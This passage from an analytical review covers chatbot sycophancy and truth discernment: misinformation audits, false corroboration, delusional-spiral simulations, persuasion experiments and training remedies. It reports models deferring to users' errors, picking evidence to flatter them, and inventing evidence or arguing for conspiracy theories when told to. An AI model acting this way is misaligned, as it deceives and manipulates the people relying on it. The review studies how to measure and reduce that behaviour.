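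Chatbots did better on more settled subjects in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The charity asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. They more often gave outdated information, or presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

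### Warnings and falsehoods on request

Chatbots often warn users, contrary to the last step in the argument, but sometimes too late to be much help. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count such responses as debunks, and under NewsGuard's rules this one would probably count as misinformation.

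A chatbot can also repeat a claim that it would reject if asked. According to Tian and Rizoiu, Chen and colleagues showed in 2026 that models correct some false premises in isolation but not when they are part of a task. The Pander Score results, in which every model deferred to users more when following instructions than in conversation, fit this pattern. So do the malign prompts in NewsGuard's audits. The remedy would be to make models point out what they already recognise as false, which is different from improving their discernment.

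*Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) tested whether voice assistants would produce false claims as realistic, radio-style audio. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ never did. NewsGuard attributes this to access to accurate news sources, but Alexa+ declined the requests, so a stricter refusal policy could explain the result equally well.

### Why the audits disagree

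NPR's encouraging result and NewsGuard's alarming one differ mostly because NPR emphasised the chatbots' successes and NewsGuard emphasised their failures. The chatbots in NPR's report debunked about 75% of the narratives, while those in NewsGuard's audits debunked 75% in July 2025 and 65% in August.

Several differences in design would be expected to give chatbots better results in NPR's test than in NewsGuard's audits. NPR used no malign prompts and tested only the six most commonly used chatbots in the United States, which left out Perplexity and Pi, the two with the worst scores in August 2025. Some of NPR's narratives were seven months old, whereas NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, when there may be few debunks to find. NewsGuard warns that anyone who repeats an audit weeks later will probably get different results for this reason.

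Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual mistake. This is close to NewsGuard's 35%, but it includes any factual mistake, whether or not a false claim from elsewhere caused it. Chatbots can make such mistakes on their own. NPR cites Washington University in St. Louis research that found about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the sources they cited.

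None of these audits isolates truth discernment. They focus on false or misleading material, so a chatbot that rejected every story would do well on most of them. They also don't record what the chatbot would have answered without the claim, or everything its search retrieved. A false answer could therefore come from a misleading question, a poor search, a lack of accurate coverage, or a failure to recognise the better of two available reports, and only the last is clearly a lack of discernment.

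Some evidence suggests that a large share of errors comes from a lack of information. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models predicted the ratings that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 claims. Curated evidence raised the best score from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The researchers concluded that the models mainly lacked the right information, not the ability to reason about it. But when someone has already selected the evidence for relevance and accuracy, the model has much less need for discernment, so a high score doesn't show that it could have picked out that evidence from a mixture of good and bad pages.

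An audit could separate these causes by controlling what the search returns. Researchers would ask a deployed chatbot neutral questions about both true news stories and hoaxes, repeating each question with no pages, an accurate page, a false page, and both pages. The answers without pages would show its priors, and the difference between its responses to accurate and false pages would measure its discernment. Repeating the test with live search would show how many additional errors come from the pages it finds.

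## What happens to people who rely on such a model

Audits show how often chatbots give false answers, and other research examines how those answers affect readers. The central risk is false corroboration, in which a user asserts something, the model shifts towards agreeing, and the user counts its agreement as independent evidence. If a user tells a chatbot that New York State has 72 counties and it agrees, she appears to have two sources, although the chatbot got the number from her.

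### How much a model's agreement is worth

Suppose the user is 70% sure of a claim. She thinks the model agrees with 90% of the true claims people put to it and 20% of the false ones. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{agrees})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{agrees})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{false})}$$

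Her odds start at 70 to 30, or about 2.3. The last fraction is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so the model's agreement should raise her odds to 10.5, which is a probability of 91%. But if the model in fact agrees with 80% of false claims, the last fraction is only 1.125, and she should be just 72% sure. The table shows the same calculation for 100 claims of which she is 70% sure:

| | What she expects | What happens |
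|---|---|---|
| True claims the model agrees with | 63 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| False claims the model agrees with | 6 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Share of agreements that are correct | 91% | 72% |

The user's only mistake is to overestimate the model's truth discernment. If a model agreed with true and false claims equally often, the last fraction would be 1 and its agreement should not change her confidence at all. She would also overreact if the model disagreed, lowering her confidence to 23% when it should fall only to 54%.

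The 80% is an illustration, but the seven small models that Wang and colleagues tested agreed with users' wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average. With that rate in place of 80%, the right figure would be 77%.

The error grows if she asks again and counts a second agreement as new evidence. Her confidence would rise from 91% to 98%, although the model may only be repeating itself.

A chatbot's agreement can mislead a user even when the model hasn't deferred to her. If she read a claim in an article and the chatbot's search finds the same article, there is still only one source, but she may count it as two. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies it and cites experiments in which people made it. In the paper's mathematical model, even an AI with useful information can make a person's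 decisions worse when the two share a good deal of information and the AI adds little of its own, because the person counts the shared evidence twice.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

A chatbot can also falsely corroborate a belief through the evidence it chooses to present. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, imagine a user who has seen some data, $d_0$, and tells a chatbot her best hypothesis. An unbiased chatbot would reply with a typical example from the real world. A sycophantic one replies with an example, $d_1$, of the kind she would see if her hypothesis were true. If she takes it for a typical example and updates by Bayes' rule, her belief in any hypothesis $h$ stays the same on average:

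$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The average is over the hypotheses a user might have stated, weighted by how likely she finds them, and the examples she might then receive. But each user becomes more confident in the hypothesis she happened to state. Suppose 1,000 users each give one hypothesis a 70% chance and a rival 30%, and about 700 state the first and 300 the second. After enough examples, each will be convinced of the hypothesis she stated, but as a group they will be no more accurate than if they had guessed at the start.

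Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another example. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, or 2, 8, 14, which fits only the real rule.

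| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Left to the chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no instructions about which examples to choose had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People who received random examples found the rule five times as often. Their average confidence also fell sharply, which suggests that many who failed realised they didn't know the rule.

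Better truth discernment would probably not have helped here. The chatbot's examples all followed the real rule, so it told participants nothing false, but it left out the examples that would have shown them their mistake. The experiment also had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it can't show that people did worse than they would have alone. The puzzle was abstract, took most people about five minutes, and had nothing at stake.

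For *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), researchers built two chatbots to help novices with machine-learning tasks. The chatbots were meant to behave alike except when a question contained a misconception. One then tended to go along with it, while the other tended to correct it. Naveed and Fain (2026) write in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* that the agreeable chatbot could make it harder for users to correct their misconceptions.

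### Long conversations with an agreeable chatbot

News organisations have reported cases of "delusional spiraling", in which people become certain of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, mention almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project. They used a simulation to test whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

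The simulated user starts out 50% sure of a true statement and has 100 exchanges with a chatbot. In each one, she states an opinion, and the chatbot sees two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever evidence best supports what she just said, even if it has to invent it. The user believes the chatbot is impartial. A simulation counts as a catastrophic spiral if she ever becomes 99% sure that the statement is false.

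Half of the users spiralled into the falsehood when the chatbot was always sycophantic, but this almost never happened when it was impartial. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. They result from a feedback loop in which each supportive reply makes the user more likely to state the same opinion next time.

Two remedies made spirals less common, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. The first limited the chatbot to true evidence, though it could still choose the evidence that suited the user. The second made the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so she judged from its replies how far to trust it. She was safest when it was so sycophantic that she could easily tell. Among users who were aware of possible sycophancy, a chatbot limited to true evidence caused more spirals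 than one that could invent evidence, probably because its bias was harder to detect.

The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require poor reasoning, but we can't use it to estimate how often real people spiral, because its user hears only from the chatbot and the researchers chose settings that seemed plausible. Real transcripts contain a lot of encouragement. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user, and the chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's ideas. But these logs came from people who had spiralled, so we don't know how much less encouragement other users receive.

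### Judging a model's answers

Users could avoid false corroboration if they could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 Americans that tested whether people can do this. Each participant read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

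When the explanations were in the models' usual style, people gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one only 59–60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers ranked the right answer higher 75–78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations failed to convey. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging them.

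Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. This finding is less certain, because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models answered with low confidence, and the models got only 50–63% of the questions right. People used to better chatbot answers would naturally guess too high.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Relying on the model was therefore reasonable for these non-specialists, even though the two models in that part of the study, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are weak by current standards.

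People were better at judging the model's answers when the wording of an explanation ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence, although their own answers didn't become more accurate. Matching the wording helps only to the extent that the model's confidence is accurate. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that more recent models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks.

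Conversational style can also affect trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were testing a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question and received a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Because every answer was false, the result doesn't show whether a chatty style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or makes all answers more believable.

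A small warning icon made no difference to trust. Some participants could also click a button to verify the answer, and nearly half of them did. Trust fell only among those who clicked, but they may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the button might not have the same effect on everyone.

### Learning that a model is unreliable

People who can't judge individual answers might still learn from experience how far to trust a model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a language model adviser (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments). The researchers told the model to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie.

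In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer, depending on whether they had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation.

| Participant's view on the last question | Correct answers revealed? | After a helpful adviser | After an unhelpful adviser |
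|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust the unhelpful adviser only when they found out the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (38% versus 48%, which isn't a statistically significant difference). The figures for unsure participants are less alarming than they look, because the researchers estimated that about 40% of them would have switched by chance, compared with only about 3% of confident participants.

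In the earlier example of false corroboration, the user could correct her mistake only by learning how often the model agrees with false claims. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know and may never find out the answer, so they may get little of the feedback that would teach them this.

In the fourth experiment, people adopted GPT-5's answer in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% when the adviser was another participant. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin by trusting these models and lose that trust only when they discover errors. This finding may apply less when more is at stake, since participants earned nothing extra for correct answers.

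### When truth is more persuasive than falsehood

If true claims are easier to argue for, people should have some protection even without feedback. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's track record couldn't explain the result. When models argued for the truth, they persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them, compared with 71% when they argued for a falsehood.

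Nearly all of this advantage came from confident participants. It was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% sure of their original answer and 17 points for those who were 90% sure. Among people who were 90% sure, models talked an estimated 60% of those with right answers and 77% of those with wrong answers out of them. People who know a subject can presumably spot problems in a false argument. The advantage disappeared when the adviser merely stated which answer was correct instead of having a conversation.

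However, people's confidence in their own answers protects them only to a limited extent. Participants were at least 90% sure of just 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who resisted false arguments in the early conversations didn't become warier of the adviser later unless they learned the correct answers. They seemed to treat each doubtful argument as an isolated problem.

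*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found in its first two experiments that models were, on average, no more persuasive when arguing for the truth than when arguing against it. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar changes.

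Large changes of mind were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

Both studies measure how persuasive a model can be when told to mislead, not how often a model with low truth discernment misleads people by accident. A model that repeats a user's own error might be less persuasive because it hasn't been told to persuade, or more persuasive because the user already agrees. Neither study tests which is more likely.

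### Corrections and accurate chatbots

The beliefs that models created in the conspiracy experiments were easy to reverse. After the misleading conversation in the first experiment, participants learned that the model had deceived them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. These corrections came immediately and addressed the exact claims each person had just read, whereas someone misled by an ordinary chatbot would first have to discover the error.

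Costello and colleagues also told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by only 4.6 points, about a third as much as without this instruction, while its arguments against conspiracy theories remained about as effective. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to, and often argued against the theory instead. GPT-4o must therefore have been able to recognise many of its own falsehoods. The 4.6-point rise came largely from true but misleading statements, similar to the selective evidence that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

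Newer models varied widely without such an instruction. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 16 to 23 points when told to promote it and allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

An accurate chatbot can also improve people's beliefs in a group. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), 1,265 people rated political statements on a five-point scale around the 2024 American election, then could change their ratings after seeing what others in their session had written. Those who saw three other people's responses moved 0.10 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.35 points for those who saw two other people's responses and one from a chatbot, tailored to their preferred news sources and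 style of argument.

Participants who had a chatbot also chose to follow people with more accurate beliefs. But the researchers had told the chatbot whether each statement was true, so it did not need truth discernment. Proma and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious chatbot of the same design could spread misinformation.

### Agreeable advice that still helps

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an ordinary, agreeable chatbot before making it.

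The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument when the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. Their answers also became 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

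Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn useful facts from the chatbot and discount its flattery. If so, typical users are less trusting than the one who expects a model to agree with only 20% of false claims. Consistent with this, choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, and Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Frequent users may already know that chatbots tend to agree, even though people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues couldn't learn from a few conversations how reliable a particular adviser was.

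The studies' different comparisons help reconcile these results with the more worrying ones. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with no chatbot, while *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared an agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one. People were 28% less willing to repair a personal conflict after imagining a chat with the agreeable version, and 10% less willing after a live chat with it. An agreeable chatbot can therefore be better than none but worse than a less agreeable one. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, although people with opposite leanings still didn't move further apart than those who had no chat.

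Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of a chatbot. The chatbot's level of sycophancy had no significant effect on how often people changed their opinions. People who talked to the version that put accuracy first were more likely to become less confident in their opinions, which could be an improvement if they had been too sure. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying to talk to, so companies that rely on users' ratings may have little reason to offer it.

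### From single users to society

Nearly all of these experiments measured individuals during or just after a short session. Claims about whole societies are inferences from these results and usually concern one of two opposite risks.

Many people who rely on the same model receive the same error. Conlon and Schwardmann report that ChatGPT has about 1 billion weekly users, so a mistake it makes consistently could reach far more people than a mistake in any one newspaper. Shared errors also don't cancel out. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copy a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time. This is an extreme case, because real users don't copy chatbots so completely and chatbots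 don't give everyone the same answer.

The second risk is that the model confirms different errors for different people. Two people who are each 70% sure of opposite claims could ask the same deferential chatbot and both come away 91% sure. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, users of the same chatbot split into groups that were certain of opposite things. The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann is the best evidence against this prediction, since people who leaned opposite ways moved closer together. But it tested single conversations about unfamiliar decisions, not convictions that people had discussed with a chatbot for months.

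How deferential a model is partly determines whether the greater risk is that its users share the same errors or that they pick up different ones. A model that ignores users' opinions gives people on both sides roughly the same answer, so its mistakes reach all of them. A deferential model adapts its answers to each user's opinion, so it spreads a wider variety of errors. Making a model less deferential would therefore reduce that variety, but could lead more people to share the same errors unless the model also became more accurate.

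Either kind of error would spread further if people repeated it. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After the model argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it, that share rose by only 4 to 9 points, although belief had risen substantially. People may be more careful about what they publish than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of errors from chatbots. But the posts were hypothetical, and people may take less care when they are only answering a friend's question.

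## Instructions and training meant to improve discernment

Training a model only to resist misleading claims can also make it reject valid corrections. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B this way. On safety questions, the share of right answers it gave up under pressure fell from 94% to 0.7%, but the share of valid corrections it accepted also fell, from 72% to 1.2%. A test of resistance alone would have missed the second drop and made the training look almost completely successful.

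According to *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), most earlier work on remedies treated sycophancy and the failure to use new information as separate problems. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends that sycophancy benchmarks report corrections alongside abandoned answers, and check at what point corrections offset abandoned answers before treating user challenges as harmful.

The break-even point depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Suppose it answers a share $p$ of questions correctly. It gives up a share $g$ of those answers when a false claim contradicts them, and fixes a share $c$ of its wrong answers when a true claim contradicts them. If every answer meets such a challenge, accuracy rises only if

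$$(1-p)\,c > p\,g$$

A model that is right half the time gains if it accepts true claims more readily than false ones, but one that is right 90% of the time gains only if it accepts true claims more than nine times as readily.

### Four instructions

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model how to treat a claim. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the basic prompt in Learn2Discern with four longer ones:

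- **Reliability:** The model rates the website's reliability before it updates.
- **Defence:** The model states whether its original answer was correct, and keeps the answer if it was.
- **Step by step:** The model reasons in writing before it gives a number.
- **Bayesian:** The model treats its previous answer as a prior belief, the claim as new evidence, and the website's reliability as the strength of that evidence.

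Rating the source first improved source discernment, but only to a correlation of 0.089.

The defence prompt improved correct defence, but the models may simply have become more stubborn.

Step-by-step reasoning improved two of the truth-related measures, but it doesn't help every model. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested it on three small models after a user had challenged their answers. The challenge lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 55.6% to 12.4%, and with step-by-step reasoning it was 8.1%. Mistral 7B also did worse with reasoning, while Qwen2.5 7B did slightly better. Beigi and colleagues attribute the poor results to a tendency to rationalise what the user said.

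The Bayesian prompt improved source discernment but lowered truth discernment, because models updated too far and abandoned more correct answers. The prompt makes the size of the update depend only on the source, but under Bayes' rule it should also depend on how sure the model already was. The drop is also partly due to the benchmark, which penalises trust in respected newspapers even though that trust might improve answers in ordinary use.

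Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend their instructions to developers of chatbots that search the web, because adding them is cheap and requires no retraining. Vaguer instructions may be less effective. Tan and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to be "cautious and critical", to accept correct information and to avoid being swayed by incorrect information. It still gave up 94.8% of its right answers to knowledge questions, compared with 96.7% without the instruction.

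### Less deference and fewer corrections

Shapira and colleagues found in their attribution experiments that models defer to credible sources as well as to users. They also tested whether the two kinds of deference rise and fall together. They added a claim to each question and compared how often a model adopted it when the user made it and when it came from a source described as trustworthy. The model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and for these the claim supported the right answer. For the other half, it supported a wrong answer.

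Across all six models tested, those that deferred less to users were also harder to correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's claim 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time.

Because half of the claims were true, these averages imply that Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the true claims from trustworthy sources, and that Sonnet 5 accepted at least about 96% of the false ones. Sonnet therefore showed almost no truth discernment once a source seemed credible, although following such a source may be reasonable given what the prompt said about it. Opus was more resistant but less sensitive to who was speaking. Its average differed by 6 points between the source and the user, compared with 20 for Sonnet.

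*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the rate of changed answers does not separate how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Differences between models might therefore only reflect how sure they were of their first answers. To avoid this problem, Shapira and colleagues also tried to make individual models less sycophantic with two system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. They used one to warn the model against being overly agreeable and the other to tell it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses.

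They also used activation steering on the two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They measured the average change that a user's wrong suggestion made to the model's activations, then added a multiple of that change while the model processed a new prompt. They chose the direction and strength that most favoured the right answer.

These measures made the models less likely to adopt claims from the trustworthy source as well as from the user. The two drops correlated at 0.87 in the four leading models and 0.90 in the open ones. The system prompts mentioned only the user, so the reduced trust in other sources was a side effect.

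The prompts also made the open models less accurate on ordinary trivia questions, even though those questions contained no user claim to agree with. The warning against agreeableness cut Llama's deference to users from 57.4% to 21.8%, but it also cut the model's trivia accuracy from 62.4% to 37.2%. In Qwen, deference barely fell (from 51.3% to 48.3%), while trivia accuracy dropped from 39.6% to 22.4%.

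### Removing 1,000 weights

Deference to users and openness to correction could fall together without having the same cause. By setting 1,000 weights to zero, Shapira and colleagues tested whether the two depend on the same parts of a model. The method needs full access to a model's weights, so they used only the two small open models:

1. For each model, they collected 512 examples in which a user's wrong suggestion or expression of doubt had made it abandon a right answer. They collected another 512 examples of ordinary behaviour, half of them factual questions and half general instructions.
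2. For each weight $w$, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss $\ell$, a number that is higher when the model finds a response less probable:

$$\Delta \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

3. The average of $\Delta$ over the sycophantic examples was the weight's pruning score. A high score meant that removing the weight should make sycophantic answers less likely. The average size of $\Delta$ over the ordinary examples, ignoring its sign, was the preservation score.
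4. In each of the model's weight matrices, they protected the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores. They then ranked the remaining weights by pruning score and set the top 1,000 to zero, about one weight in ten million.

On new questions, deference to users fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. As a control, the researchers removed 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices, which left both rates almost unchanged.

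The targeted pruning preserved most other abilities. Accuracy on trivia stayed within a point of the original in both models, although Qwen lost 3.6 points on a broad test of academic subjects. The pruned models could still learn from examples in a prompt. In one task, they had to work out which meaningless labels, such as "foo" and "bar", stood for positive and negative reviews. Llama's accuracy on this task fell from 90% to 88%, and Qwen's rose from 62% to 68%.

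Although the selection of weights had used no claims from trustworthy sources, pruning weakened the models' response to them about as much as their response to users. The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported, before and after pruning:

| Claim | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| False, from the user | 5.59 to 3.63 (−35%) | 16.37 to 9.42 (−42%) |
| False, from a reliable source | 6.49 to 3.88 (−40%) | 24.97 to 15.91 (−36%) |
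| True, from the user | 5.91 to 2.95 (−50%) | 19.06 to 13.29 (−30%) |
| True, from a reliable source | 6.14 to 2.86 (−53%) | 24.86 to 18.72 (−25%) |

For example, suppose Llama gives the right answer a probability of 1%, and a reliable source then supports that answer. A rise of 6.14 would take the probability to about 82%, but a rise of 2.86 would take it to only 15%.

Pruning weakened true claims more than false ones in Llama, the opposite of what a remedy for low truth discernment should do. In Qwen, it weakened false claims somewhat more. The experiment is good evidence that the two behaviours share some mechanisms in these models, but the harm from disrupting those mechanisms clearly varies, and much larger models could differ again.

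### Training on both kinds of change

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia point out that training a model to agree less is fairly simple if developers can reliably detect agreement. Keeping the other benefits of preference training is harder. Several groups have tried to protect one of those benefits by training models both to reject falsehoods and to accept corrections. Most used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

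Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, drew pairs of better and worse replies from debates. Two small models discussed trivia questions, giving several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored higher if it gave the right answer or led to right answers later in the debate. In some pairs the model kept its own answer in the better reply, and in others it accepted the other model's answer. The researchers balanced the two kinds.

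After this balanced training, Llama 3.1 70B kept 80.4% of its right answers when challenged, up from 54.5%, and corrected 68.7% of its wrong ones, up from 61.5%. When trained only to resist challenges, it corrected 13.7% of its wrong answers. Balanced training still involved a trade-off for Mistral 7B, which kept 53.0% of its right answers, up from 25.3%, but corrected 59.2% of its wrong ones, down from 65.6%.

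Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the trained 8B version of Llama decided whether to switch answers. They could predict about 96% of its decisions from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. This is close to what truth discernment requires, but a model that relies on plausibility can still choose a false answer when the true one seems less likely.

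Tan and colleagues tested a similar method on harder material. Their messages introduced true and false claims with the same words ("The correct answer is actually..."), usually followed by an argument, so the models couldn't tell them apart by format. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B after three such messages. The last column is Nee and colleagues' selectivity score, calculated here as the fourth column minus the third.

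| Questions | Remedy | Right answers given up | Corrections accepted | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 2.1 |
| Knowledge | Cautious instruction | 94.8% | 98.6% | 3.8 |
| Knowledge | Trained to resist | 6.6% | 14.4% | 7.8 |
| Knowledge | Trained on both | 73.5% | 89.4% | 15.9 |
| Safety | None | 94.2% | 71.7% | −22.5 |
| Safety | Cautious instruction | 81.1% | 87.3% | 6.3 |
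| Safety | Trained to resist | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.6 |
| Safety | Trained on both | 14.0% | 70.3% | 56.4 |

On the safety questions, training on both goals largely avoided the trade-off. The model gave up far fewer right answers and accepted almost as many corrections as before. On the knowledge questions, it still gave up nearly three-quarters of its right answers. It had initially answered only 37.5% of these questions correctly, so it probably lacked the knowledge to recognise many of the false claims. This kind of training can teach a model to use its knowledge when judging a claim, but it adds little knowledge.

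How much accuracy a model loses by resisting correction also depends on its starting accuracy. Suppose a false claim challenges every right answer and a true one challenges every wrong answer. On the knowledge questions, the model trained only to resist would finish with 43% right, compared with 63% for the untrained model and 66% for the one trained on both. On the safety questions, the model trained only to resist starts with about 90% right and has few errors to correct, so it would finish with 90% right, compared with 84% for the model trained on both.

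Beigi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning that leads to a model's answer. Their software explored many lines of reasoning and rewarded the model for each step that reduced uncertainty about the correct answer, and for correct final answers. When challenged with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", the three models were 50–60% accurate with the training, compared with 12–18% without it. This was about the same as their accuracy with no challenge.

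The trained models also accepted 65–80% of users' corrections, compared with 27–47% for models trained on examples of disagreeing with mistaken users. The paper gives no acceptance rate for the untrained models, so the method may have preserved that rate or only reduced it less than the other training did. The gains carried over only partly to new situations. Llama 2's accuracy was 48–52% when it was trained and tested on the same form of sycophancy, but 32–35% when the forms differed.

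The least encouraging results come from *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which trained four small open models on four sets of questions. The models were shown either a user's unsupported wrong answer or a reference note containing evidence for the right one. Training Llama 3.1 8B only to withstand pressure from the user reduced the share of right answers it abandoned on a fact-checking set by 32.9 points, but also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected by about 50 points.

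Training on both goals improved both behaviours in nine of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Qwen3 8B accounted for three of the seven failures. It had little room to improve because it gave up only 17.1% of its right answers before this training.

The reference notes in this study always supported the right answer, so a model could get a perfect score by trusting every note and ignoring every opinion. Such a model would have learned the useful skill of telling evidence from pressure, but it could still accept a false web page that looked like a reference note. Tan and colleagues' method is a better test of truth discernment because its true and false claims looked alike.

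### How far the two behaviours can be separated

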